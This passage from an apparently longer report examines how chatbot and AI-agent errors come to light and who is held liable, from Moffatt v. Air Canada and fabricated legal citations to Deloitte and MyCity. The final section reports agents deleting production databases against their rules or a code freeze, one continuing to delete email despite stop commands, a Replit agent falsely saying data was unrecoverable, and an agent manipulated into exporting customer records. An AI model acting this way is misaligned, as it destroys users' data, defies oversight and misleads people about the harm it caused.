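Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. Courts had reached similar conclusions about older technology. Sookman cites a 1972 American appeal decision that held an insurer to a renewal its computer had issued, and a Canadian judge who wrote that automating an action does not avoid liability for it. It is a separate question whether the same reasoning covers an agent that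 acts for a company.

### What Moffatt's case left unknown

Nobody established how the chatbot worked. Moffatt received the advice 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Sookman later added a note citing a report that Air Canada's chatbot was not built with AI. If so, it was not a chatbot in the sense of an AI system that produces text, and an employee may have written a misleading answer or failed to update an old one. The case is therefore poor evidence of how language models invent policies, though it is good evidence of how a tribunal handles wrong automated advice.

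It is also unknown how many other customers the chatbot misled. If it drew on a fixed script, everyone who asked the same question could have received the same wrong answer. The airline's promise to update the chatbot suggests that the wording was still in use in February 2023. Some customers may have read the advice and never applied, and others may have given up when the airline refused. Few people would keep a screenshot, write to the airline for months and file a claim over a few hundred dollars, as Moffatt did.

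The ruling has little weight as a precedent. AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* describes the tribunal as an online body that resolves certain claims of up to C$5,000, and Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* compares it to Ontario's small claims court. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts or its own members in later cases. The Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's highest trial court, can review them, as it did in *Air Passenger Rights v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025).

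Specialists were more positive about the result than the reasoning. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to a private law discussion list, Low (2024) thought Rivers must be right that a company is responsible for its false statements whatever technology it uses to make them. Steve Hedley, who had raised the case on the list, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially.

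### Cursor's invented login policy

Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, had a similar problem in April 2025, but its makers settled the matter in public within days. The program was logging some users out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to customer support, and "Sam" replied that a subscription now covered only one device. Sam was an AI system, though its emails did not make that clear, and it had invented the policy.

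The user posted the reply on Reddit, and others announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions. Cursor responded there within hours that the policy did not exist and that an AI support bot had written the answer. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, later apologised on the forum Hacker News. He wrote that the company had refunded the user, that a change meant to improve security had probably caused the logouts, and that Cursor would now label AI replies to support emails.

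Cursor accepted responsibility at once, whereas Air Canada fought a claim for C$880. The difference may reflect the companies' incentives rather than their character. Air Canada's chatbot had promised a benefit that the airline did not offer, so honouring the promise would have cost money, possibly in payments to many customers. Cursor's chatbot, Sam, had denied customers something that Cursor did offer, so the company gave up nothing by disowning the answer and kept subscribers who were about to leave. A company is likely to argue more when its chatbot's mistake favours the customer.

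The two errors also came to light differently. Moffatt was dealing with the airline alone, while many Cursor users had the same login trouble and could discuss it in public, so they quickly noticed a rule that nobody had announced.

### When nobody admits using AI

Air Canada and Cursor both accepted that their chatbots had produced the wrong answers. Lawyers who file fabricated citations often deny that a chatbot produced them, or blame something else, and the court may never find out what happened.

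Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) describes *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026. A lawyer's brief in a criminal appeal cited two cases that did not exist. The lawyer admitted this, and admitted checking too little, but denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief and could not explain how the citations had got there. The court struck out the citations and the related arguments and referred the lawyer for possible discipline, without deciding where the citations had come from.

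The denial could be true, since a person can invent a citation or copy one from a colleague who used a chatbot. But a denial is weak evidence, as another case before the same court shows. According to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026), the judges described a brief by the Omaha lawyer Greg Lake as "potentially AI-generated" in March 2026 and called for an investigation. Lake had at first denied using AI and later admitted it, Divorce.law reports. Of the brief's 63 citations, 57 were defective, which gave the judges much more evidence than the two in *State v. Smith*.

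An error's unconfirmed origin can come to be treated as fact once someone records it. Axis Intelligence keeps a tracker of incidents involving language models, and its rules exclude judgments that find false citations without establishing their source. Newsroom America found one such judgment, *State v. Smith*, in the tracker. The entry correctly reported the lawyer's denial but listed generative AI as the system involved.

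### The typing-error defence

Some lawyers offer an innocent explanation, and a court then has to decide whether to believe it. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an immigration case in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the opening brief cited two cases that did not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". The government's lawyers did not point this out. William Rounds, a lawyer for the immigrants, noticed the problem while preparing for the hearing. His colleague Mike Sethi, the only lawyer named on the brief, then asked the court to correct two "typographical errors" by substituting the real cases *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*.

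The judges had no record of how the brief was written, but they could compare the false citations with the real cases they were supposedly meant to cite. To turn *Udo* into "Eduardo", a typist would have had to get the name, the volume and the page wrong. "Lay" also had the wrong year. The real cases did not support the points in the brief either. The brief had cited "Lay" on affidavits, which *Lai* does not mention, and Sethi had asked to change the word "affidavits" in the brief as well as the citation. The non-existent "Eduardo" also appeared in a brief that Sethi had filed in another case.

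At the hearing, Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, but conceded under further questioning that it was possible. A law graduate without a licence had written the briefs, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases cited in them. The two lawyers said they had not suspected AI because the firm had a rule against it. In their written response, they accepted that AI had "more likely than not" produced the errors. The judges agreed, but never identified the tool. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1571* records the case under "probable hallucinations", which fits the evidence better than an unqualified claim would.

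On 3 June 2026 the judges fined Sethi and Rounds $2,500 each and suspended them from the court for six months. They said they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted the AI use when they first asked to correct the brief. The judges could not fully reconstruct where the errors came from, but for the next two years every lawyer at the firm must declare in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether anyone used generative AI and, if so, which tool.

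Lawyers make real typing errors, and some look like fabrications at first. In the Sixth Circuit's *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the judges left typos and sloppy citations out of their list of fakes, and said the list would have been far longer if they had included the doubtful ones. The number of fabrications a court finds therefore depends partly on how leniently it treats unclear cases.

Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer, tried a similar excuse in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), in the US District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina. The brief he filed on 23 December 2025 misquoted real decisions and misdescribed their holdings. When the opponent pointed this out, Renfer blamed a clerical error and said he had accidentally filed an unfinished draft. At a hearing on 10 March 2026, he read out an apology that did not mention AI either. When Judge Robert Numbers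 took him through the false passages, Renfer finally testified that he had saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up.

Judge Numbers did not believe Renfer's claim that he had panicked. Renfer dated the accident to 22 December, eight days before the deadline, yet he filed the brief the next day. The head of his office told the judge that he was hearing about the AI for the first time. The fabrications had been easy to demonstrate, but finding out how they got into the brief took 77 days from the filing and depended on sworn testimony.

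### Several lawyers on one brief

Even when everyone agrees that a chatbot invented a citation, a court may have to decide which of the people who handled the document is responsible. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, both sides filed fabricated citations. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who drafted the filings and a local lawyer whose electronic signature was also on them. The city's out-of-state lawyer, Kathryn Williams, used AI for research, and her counterpart, Kathleen Wilson, used a program called First Drafts to write the opposing brief. Neither checked the results. The two local lawyers had not reviewed the filings and did not know about the AI.

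All four lawyers admitted breaking their duty to check what they filed. Judge Sharion Aycock found that the drafters were more responsible, but that the local lawyers' signatures made them responsible too. On 8 June 2026 she removed all four from the case. The Mississippi Free Press' *AI hallucinations prompt Mississippi judge to boot all lawyers from case* reports that she also barred two of them from her district's courts for two years. *The Weekly Inference*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, says these two were the out-of-state lawyers.

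Neither client had done anything wrong, but both lost their lawyers and their trial date of 23 March 2026, which Aycock had cancelled after the hearing on the false citations. A sanction settles which lawyer answers to the court, but it does not necessarily make up for the delay to the client.

Blame was harder to divide in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. The law firm Butler Snow was defending the former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. On 7 and 12 May 2025 the firm filed two motions that together contained five false citations. The prisoner's side reported them on 15 May, and four days later the firm's lawyers confirmed that the citations came from ChatGPT. Judge Anna Manasco then had to consider the responsibility of five lawyers whose names appeared on one or both motions.

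| Lawyer | Part in the motions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Reeves, partner | Added the citations from ChatGPT without checking them | Reprimanded and removed from the case |
| William Cranford | Drafted, signed and filed both motions; read Reeves's additions only for grammar and typing errors | Reprimanded and removed from the case |
| William Lunsford, head of the practice group | Did not review the first motion; briefly scanned the second | Reprimanded and removed from the case |
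| Daniel Chism, associate | Received drafts by email but did no work on the motions | Released |
| Lynette Potter | Did no work on the motions; Cranford added her name to the second by mistake | Released |

Two of the three lawyers whom Judge Manasco punished, Lunsford and Cranford, had relied on a colleague to check the citations. Lunsford expected whoever added a citation to have verified it, and would not have expected Cranford to recheck a senior colleague's additions. Cranford did not normally do so. The third lawyer, Reeves, had broken the firm's policy by using ChatGPT for legal research without written permission. He asked Manasco not to punish the others for his error, but she did not accept that he alone should answer for it.

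Manasco also released the firm, although the federal rule on signatures normally makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations. Butler Snow had warned its staff about invented material in June 2023. After the incident, it paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and that firm found no more fabrications. Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025) reports that Manasco cited Butler Snow's repeated warnings as a reason to give the three lawyers more than a fine and a reprimand.

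Chism's release is hard to reconcile with *Withers*, where the two local lawyers had not worked on the filings either. One difference is that their electronic signatures were on those filings, while Chism's name only appeared in a list at the end of a motion that Cranford had signed. Butler Snow had no policy on whose names should appear there. Listing the whole team can therefore obscure who has vouched for a document.

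### How a signature replaces an investigation

These cases rest on the rule that whoever signs a court filing answers for what it contains. In ordinary federal lawsuits, the rule comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Judges ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done at the time of signing, so honest belief is not enough. Appeals courts have a similar rule, and the Ninth Circuit treats a signature as a statement that the signer has reviewed the filing and takes responsibility for its accuracy.

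The rule lets a court decide who is responsible for an error without finding out how it arose. Suppose a lawyer files a brief citing a case that does not exist, and nobody knows how the citation got there. A chatbot may have invented it, an assistant may have copied it from an old brief, or the lawyer may have misremembered it. Whichever happened, the lawyer signed the brief without looking the case up. The judge only needs to search a database to confirm that the case does not exist and check the last page of the brief to see who signed it.

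That is why the Nebraska judges could refer a lawyer for discipline without knowing whether AI was involved. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the judges explained that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file, whatever happened during the drafting. Numbers held Renfer responsible for his authorities "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief". Lawyers are also held responsible when the tool is known. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer and held him in contempt for failing to verify a brief that contained witnesses and testimony ChatGPT had made up.

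Moffatt's case has the same structure. Rivers did not know whether the chatbot was a language model or a script, and did not need to, because the airline had published the answer on its own website. But the claim required a finding of negligence, and a company that can show it tested its chatbot carefully might avoid that finding. A lawyer who has not read the cited cases has no comparable defence. The signatory rule is clearer partly because the duty it enforces is easy to perform.

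Where an error came from still matters when a lawyer has to explain it. The *LNU* judges wrote that the source of a false citation was irrelevant to discipline except for the duty of candour, meaning honesty towards the court. Candour accounted for much of the penalty in that case. Rounds's name was not on the brief, but the judges punished him for what he told them about it afterwards. He got into trouble because he ruled out AI when he could not have known whether it was the source. Someone who does not know where an error came from can safely say so.

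Rule 11 also has gaps. It does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence before trial, such as the two in *Johnson v. Dunn*. It also applied poorly to *Fivehouse*, where Renfer's legal arguments were sound even though his quotations were false. Judge Numbers instead used the court's general power to punish abuse of its process, and he limited the sanction to a public reprimand because Renfer had already lost his job.

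A more serious problem is that courts often stop investigating once they know whom to punish. Fewer than a third of the orders in Pfefferkorn's sample named the AI tool. Most of these disputes end before facts come out that would help show which systems invent citations, or whether a new version does so less often.

### Whether the developer ever pays

AI developers have had almost no part in these disputes, and no court appears to have held one liable for a false citation in a legal filing. The lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* and the New Mexico case had used OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Wilson had used First Drafts, but none of the judges held the company behind the tool responsible for the result.

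Rule 11 allows a judge to punish lawyers, law firms and the parties to a lawsuit. A software company is normally none of these, so a Rule 11 sanction against a lawyer does not mean that the court considered the developer and cleared it. Somebody would have to bring a separate claim against the developer, as Moffatt did against Air Canada, and the judge would then have to decide what the developer owed the person suing.

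A lawyer would be in a weak position to bring that claim. Sookman notes that AI companies commonly disclaim liability for hallucinations in their terms of service. The lawyer would also have to explain why they put a false citation into a signed document without reading it. Numbers wrote that a lawyer who hands core research and writing to generative AI "assumes the risk" of fictitious authorities. Wilson said she had not known that AI could invent cases, and Aycock did not believe her.

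Numbers based his view partly on foreseeability, reasoning that anyone can by now expect these tools to fabricate legal authorities. The same reasoning could count against a developer, which can foresee the problem at least as well as a lawyer can. A client who loses a case because of a false citation would be a more sympathetic claimant, since the client neither chose the tool nor signed the brief. But the obvious person for the client to sue is the lawyer, who owed the client a professional duty and is much easier to blame.

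In Moffatt's case, too, the company that offered the chatbot to customers was responsible for its error. The decision does not mention who built the chatbot. If an outside supplier did, the airline might have tried to recover the C$812.02 under their contract, but Moffatt did not have to wait for the two companies to resolve that dispute.

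## Chatbot errors that nobody is assigned to check

Outside court, most chatbot text has no opposing party or judge to check it. A restaurant owner who asks a chatbot about the law on tips reads the answer alone, and a government department may trust the consultants who write its reports.

### Invented references in two government reports

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system behind its welfare penalties. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she had not written. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that does not appear to exist, and it gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney.

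Deloitte explained how this had happened in a letter to the Department of Finance dated 2 September 2025. Shortly before issuing the report, Deloitte staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house AI tool, to complete and format the citations. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Formatting looks like clerical work, so a reviewer might check a citation's punctuation but not whether the book exists.

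Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors after publication. Accounting Times reports that he noticed more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues. The Australian Financial Review raised the concerns with the department on 22 August, 49 days after the report's date. Crawford confirmed that the two books did not exist. In a small field, a scholar may doubt that a colleague's book exists because they have never heard of it.

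The Carney citation was harder to catch because the article is real. According to the newspaper's enquiry, Deloitte cited it to support a point about software design, but it argues against overly restrictive conditions on welfare. Anyone who searched for the author and journal would have found the article, and would have had to read it to see the mismatch.

More errors emerged after one person had checked the report. Emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that the same journalist sent a second list five days later, this time about court cases. Deloitte found further errors when it re-examined the report. The Finance Department later told a Senate hearing that it had learned of the problem from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*.

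Deloitte told the Finance Department that it had informed its client, the employment department, of the "nature and cause" of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied on 8 September that Deloitte's staff had apologised for poorly transcribed references but had never told her department that AI was the cause. She wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and she asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte repaid that amount, less than a quarter of the contract's value.

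Deloitte supplied a corrected report on 26 September and maintained that its findings were unaffected. This may be right, because much of the review concerned computer code. But if the references could be wrong without affecting the findings, readers could not have used them to test the findings. In its covering letter, Deloitte said that the new version discloses an AI tool the department had approved for analysing code, but it did not mention any disclosure of the AI use that had damaged the citations.

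Errors in a second Deloitte report came to light three months after those in the first. In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a health staffing plan for which it had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. On 22 November The Independent, a local news site, reported that the plan cited research papers that did not exist. Deloitte Canada said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and it stood by its recommendations.

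This error lasted about six months, more than three times as long as the Australian one. In both reports, the false references named living researchers, who could say they had never written the work. Nobody could have said this if the authors had been invented too.

### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. It was part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's online services, and officials promised trustworthy information from more than 2,000 city web pages. Reporters from the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested it and published their findings on 29 March 2024. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) lists some of the chatbot's answers, including that employers could take workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords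 could discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two practices are illegal, and so is the third except in rare circumstances.

The reporters published about five months after the launch, but nobody knows when the chatbot first gave each wrong answer. The reporters had lost nothing because of its advice and had no claim against the city. The website was open to everyone and the city's laws are public, so anyone who thought to test the chatbot could have done so.

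Repeating a test is harder than looking up a court case, because a chatbot can answer the same question in different ways. A tenants' lawyer posted a screenshot in which the chatbot said New Yorkers could not withhold rent when a landlord fails to make repairs. The reporters asked his exact question twice and got very different answers, so his screenshot was their only evidence of the first one.

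After the errors were discovered, Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix them but kept the chatbot online. The city added a warning not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. When the reporters asked, the chatbot told them they could use it for professional business advice.

The city later improved some answers and apparently limited the questions the chatbot would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, more than 22 months after the first report. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, was looking for savings and called the chatbot "functionally unusable". A member of his transition team had seen the reporters' work.

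The disagreement was about whether a warning and a promise of improvement were enough, not about whether the chatbot had given the answers. At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, had mentioned Air Canada's trouble with its chatbot and said it "can't happen to government". He may have been right in one respect, since neither of The Markup's two later articles names anyone who, like Moffatt, followed the chatbot's advice and then sought compensation for a loss.

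### A test of voting advice

Researchers ran a much larger test of public advice from seven AI services before the midterm elections of November 2026. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the study, which McQue covered for NPR. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) explains that the researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people search for, and put them to each service in the same words. By 26 October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

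The overall error rate in the October sample was 13.9%, but it varied widely between services. On voting questions, Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The researchers also tested some questions in Spanish, and 32% of the Spanish voting answers were a refusal, an error message or nothing, against 14% in English, though a voter who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere.

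According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected to the test conditions. A spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said the researchers had done part of their work through an API, a connection meant for software developers, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against those on the web and found them comparable.

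It is reasonable to object that ordinary users might not have seen the same errors. Anthropic sets default instructions for Claude on its own website and had recently changed them to improve its responses to requests for voting advice, so Claude can answer differently there than it does elsewhere. The reply answers this objection directly but relies on an internal comparison. Evidence from real voters could help settle the matter, but it is very hard to get.

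### Why the people misled usually cannot be identified

AI companies can estimate how often people ask chatbots about elections. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the share on Election Day at more than 5%. Neither figure measures how many people acted on a wrong answer.

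Suppose 10,000 people ask chatbots how to vote, and 5.9% of them, the rate in the October sample, get an answer that could mislead them. Of those 590 people, some have already registered or will check the official website, and others would have missed the deadline anyway. Perhaps 20 lose their vote because of the chatbot, or perhaps 200.

To identify even one of these voters, an investigator would need a record of the conversation, the name of the person who had it, and evidence that this person relied on the answer and would otherwise have voted. The AI company may have the conversation, and the election office may have a registration form that arrived too late, but normally nobody can match the two. States United points out that a voter who gets a wrong answer may also submit an incomplete application or go to the wrong polling place. Such a voter could easily blame their own memory or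 the election office.

The person harmed by a chatbot's error may never have seen the chatbot. If a restaurant owner keeps part of the tips on MyCity's advice, the waiters lose money. They may notice, but they have no reason to suspect a chatbot, and the owner believes the practice is legal. Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024) quotes a city spokesperson who said the site had given thousands of people accurate answers and had a feedback option. Users have to suspect an answer is wrong before they report it, so neither the owner nor the waiters are likely to report this one.

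Air Canada's refusal to pay alerted Moffatt to the error. Without such a refusal, a user may never learn that the advice was wrong. Errors in public advice therefore tend to be found through testing, with no known victims, even when they have probably harmed someone.

### A reporter accused of other people's crimes

A false accusation has an identifiable victim, but that person may be the last to hear of it. In 2024, Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it would treat his articles. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) reports that it described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on the bereaved. It also gave out his contact details. Bernklau had reported on trials for years, and Copilot had attributed the defendants' crimes to him.

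The AI Incident Database dates the Bernklau incident to 16 August 2024, but Copilot may have given similar answers before then to anyone who looked him up. A prospective employer who read them might have rejected him and would have had no reason to tell him why. Bernklau could see at once that the claims were false, but he found them only because he was curious about his own work. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* warns that the same confusion could affect lawyers, judges and others whose work involves people accused of crimes.

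Microsoft removed the false claims, but they later reappeared. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so there is no single text to correct, as there is with a newspaper article. Bernklau's name still appeared alongside descriptions of crimes in years of court reports, which probably made the error easy to repeat. Someone in his position has to keep asking the chatbot about himself to find out whether a correction has lasted.

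It was also unclear who should answer for the accusations. The German broadcaster SWR reported that prosecutors had rejected Bernklau's criminal complaint because no real person had made the statements. That reasoning does not prevent a civil claim against the company, but it contrasts with the Air Canada decision, in which Rivers held the airline responsible for its chatbot's words without asking whether a person had written them.

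### Conversations over ten months

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns harm attributed to a relationship with chatbots rather than to one false statement that somebody could look up. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. Since April 2023 he had used Character.AI, a service on which people talk to chatbots that play invented characters. In October 2024 Garcia sued the service's maker, Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. She alleged that the chatbots had drawn her son into an emotional and sexualised relationship and contributed to his death.

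Setzer's parents had noticed that he was becoming withdrawn and had arranged for him to see a therapist. His conversations with a chatbot were private, and his parents did not know about his attachment to it until after he died. The error is also hard to date, because a message that seems harmless in April may look different after ten months of similar ones.

The saved messages showed much of what the chatbot had said, but they could not establish that it had caused his death. The New York Times published one exchange in which the chatbot told him not to hurt himself, while Garcia's complaint relied on others that she said had encouraged him. To win at trial, she would have needed evidence about his state of mind and about what would probably have happened without the chatbot. Causation was much easier to judge in Moffatt's case, where it concerned only a ticket purchase.

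The defendants denied liability. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output, and Google said it had not designed or run the service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. A judge at that stage assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. In January 2026 the two sides told the court they had agreed in principle to settle. No jury had heard the evidence, and causation remained undecided.

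### What governs discovery

Discovery in these cases depended on whether anyone had a reason to check, a way to check and access to the output. The table shows these conditions and how long discovery took.

| Case | Time to discovery | Reason to check | Way to check | Access to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | 49 days | An academic knew the supposed authors' field | Ask the authors | Published report |
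| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | About six months | Reporters took an interest in a public plan | Ask the authors | Published report |
| MyCity | About five months after launch | Reporters chose to test a public service | Compare answers with city law | Open website |
| Voting advice | Less than a month | A non-profit paid for a test | Compare answers with official rules | Testers saw their own answers, not voters' |
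| Copilot | Unknown | Bernklau was curious about his own articles | He knew his own past | Anyone could ask, but he had to think of it |
| Character.AI | About ten months after first use | His parents were worried about him | Read the conversations | Private until after his death |

Errors in the two Deloitte cases and MyCity took longer to discover than those in the court cases with exact dates, which took 7, 14 and 22 days. The comparison is rough because there are few cases and the MyCity figure is counted from the launch. The researchers in the voting test found errors quickly because they asked the questions in order to check the answers, so the test does not show how soon a voter would notice the same mistakes.

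The most common obstacle seems to have been that people had no reason to check. Deloitte's client could have looked up the books cited in the report, and a business owner could have compared MyCity's advice with the law. Both expected their source to be reliable, so checking would have meant repeating work they had hoped to avoid. The errors were found by people with no stake in the answer, who checked out of professional interest or because testing was their job.

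Setzer's parents, by contrast, had a strong reason to look but no access. In Australia, publication gave access to an academic whom neither Deloitte nor the department had asked to read the report. If the department had kept the report internal, the invented books might still be in its footnotes.

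## How quickly harm done by AI agents is discovered

Chatbot errors often went unnoticed because nobody had a reason to check. Some agent errors cause damage that prompts people to check. If an agent deletes the database a business runs on, the business stops working and its staff soon notice. Other agent errors leave everything looking normal, and people have taken months to find them.

### Two deleted databases

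An AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Crane, the company's founder, explains how it happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane was using Cursor, the coding program whose support bot had invented a login policy a year earlier, and the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

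The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of a system for testing changes. When a login credential did not match, the agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and its rules forbade destructive commands. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the backups in the same volume. The deletion erased both in nine seconds.

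Crane complained publicly to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the discovery delay was ten minutes at most. The consequences lasted for days. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April.

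Nine months earlier, an agent made by Replit had deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a company founder who was building an application with it. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, so the agent should have changed nothing. According to Tom's Hardware, he discovered the deletion on the ninth day of the project. His posts from 18 July 2025, reproduced by LatestLY, describe a productive day's work and then the deletion, so he probably noticed it within hours. When he asked the agent about it, it replied that it had deleted the database without permission.

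### Why ten minutes was too late

Discovering a harm late and having no time to prevent it are different problems, and Wang and colleagues classify them separately. In their terms, a failure "goes undetected" if nobody notices it before it affects later actions or other people. "No timely intervention" means that people can see the failure but have no real opportunity to stop it. The difference comes down to three lengths of time. Somebody can prevent a harm only if

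$$d + r < h$$

where d is the discovery delay, r is the time a person needs to respond, and h is the time between the error and the harm. In the housing office example, d was 42 days and h only 29, so the discovery came too late.

For PocketOS, h was nine seconds. Noticing the deletion after one minute instead of ten would not have saved the database. Even if Crane had been watching the screen, he would have had only nine seconds to read the command, realise that it affected live data and stop it.

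Harm can also continue after someone discovers it, because stopping the agent takes time. Wang and colleagues describe a director of AI alignment at Meta who watched an agent built with OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents, start deleting her email in bulk. She noticed the problem immediately and sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept going. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Discovering the problem quickly still helped, because she stopped the agent before it deleted more.

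When a person decides what to do with a chatbot's output, there is usually more time to catch an error than with an agent. But a system that only writes text can also leave no time to intervene if its output goes straight to the public. Wang and colleagues give the example of Apple Intelligence, whose summaries of BBC news alerts were shown to users without human review. It told them that a darts player had won a championship whose final had not yet been played.

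The speed of the PocketOS deletion was partly due to Railway. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the request had valid credentials, so the company's system executed it like any other. An employee who sent the same command by mistake would have lost the data just as quickly. An agent may be more likely to send it, or may send many more commands in a day, but one deletion is not enough evidence for either.

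Railway responded by increasing h. Tom's Hardware reports that deletions requested in this way had taken effect immediately and could not be undone, and that Railway now delays them by 48 hours. With that delay, Crane's ten minutes would have been more than enough. Replit made a similar change after Lemkin's complaint. Fortune (2025) reports that it began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent's mistake while building an application should no longer affect real data. It also improved its tools for restoring data and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

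A delay works for deletions because a company can keep the data until the delay ends. It is less useful when an agent sends information to someone else. Wang and colleagues describe another case, in which someone used a routine-sounding request to get a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records. The firm's system logged the export only after the data had left, and no later command could bring it back.

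### The agent's own account of the damage

Lemkin asked the Replit agent whether he could get the data back. It told him that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier state, was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. Fortune reports that he suspected the agent either had made up its answer or did not know what recovery options existed.

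The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that reversed database changes. But the guide said that the rollback affected the "development environment", and Lemkin had lost live data, so he could reasonably have doubted that it would work.

The false answer was much more like a chatbot error than the deletion was, because it was confident text that could do harm only if Lemkin believed it and gave up. It was also much harder to discover. He could see that the database was missing, but he couldn't tell whether it could be restored unless someone tried. If he had accepted the answer, a temporary loss would have become permanent, and he might never have learned that the answer was false.

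The agent in the PocketOS case disclosed more. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Crane did not need the explanation to discover the deletion, since the data had already disappeared.

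### Applications that work but expose data

Lovable, a Swedish company, offers an AI system that builds websites and applications from plain-language descriptions. Its customers often have no technical training, so they judge the result by whether it works. Many of the applications store their data with Supabase, a database service, where access rules determine which records each visitor can read. If those rules are missing, strangers can read users' data, but the application looks the same in normal use.

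In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes finding this fault on 20 March 2025 in a site that exposed the email addresses of about 500 users. The next day he and a colleague, Kody Low, ran an automated scan of 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase. The access rules were missing or too weak in 170 of them, about 10%. The scan covered only home pages, so the true number may have been higher. In *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, Albergotti (2025) reports that the exposed data included names, financial information and keys to paid AI services.

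Wang and colleagues instead report that more than 170 applications shipped with a backwards access check written by Lovable's agent. This merges two separate discoveries. The backwards check was in a single application, which the entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined in February 2026. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* quotes Khan describing the check and, separately, referring to the scan of 1,645 projects. The 170 applications had missing or inadequate rules, and there is no evidence that they had the backwards check.

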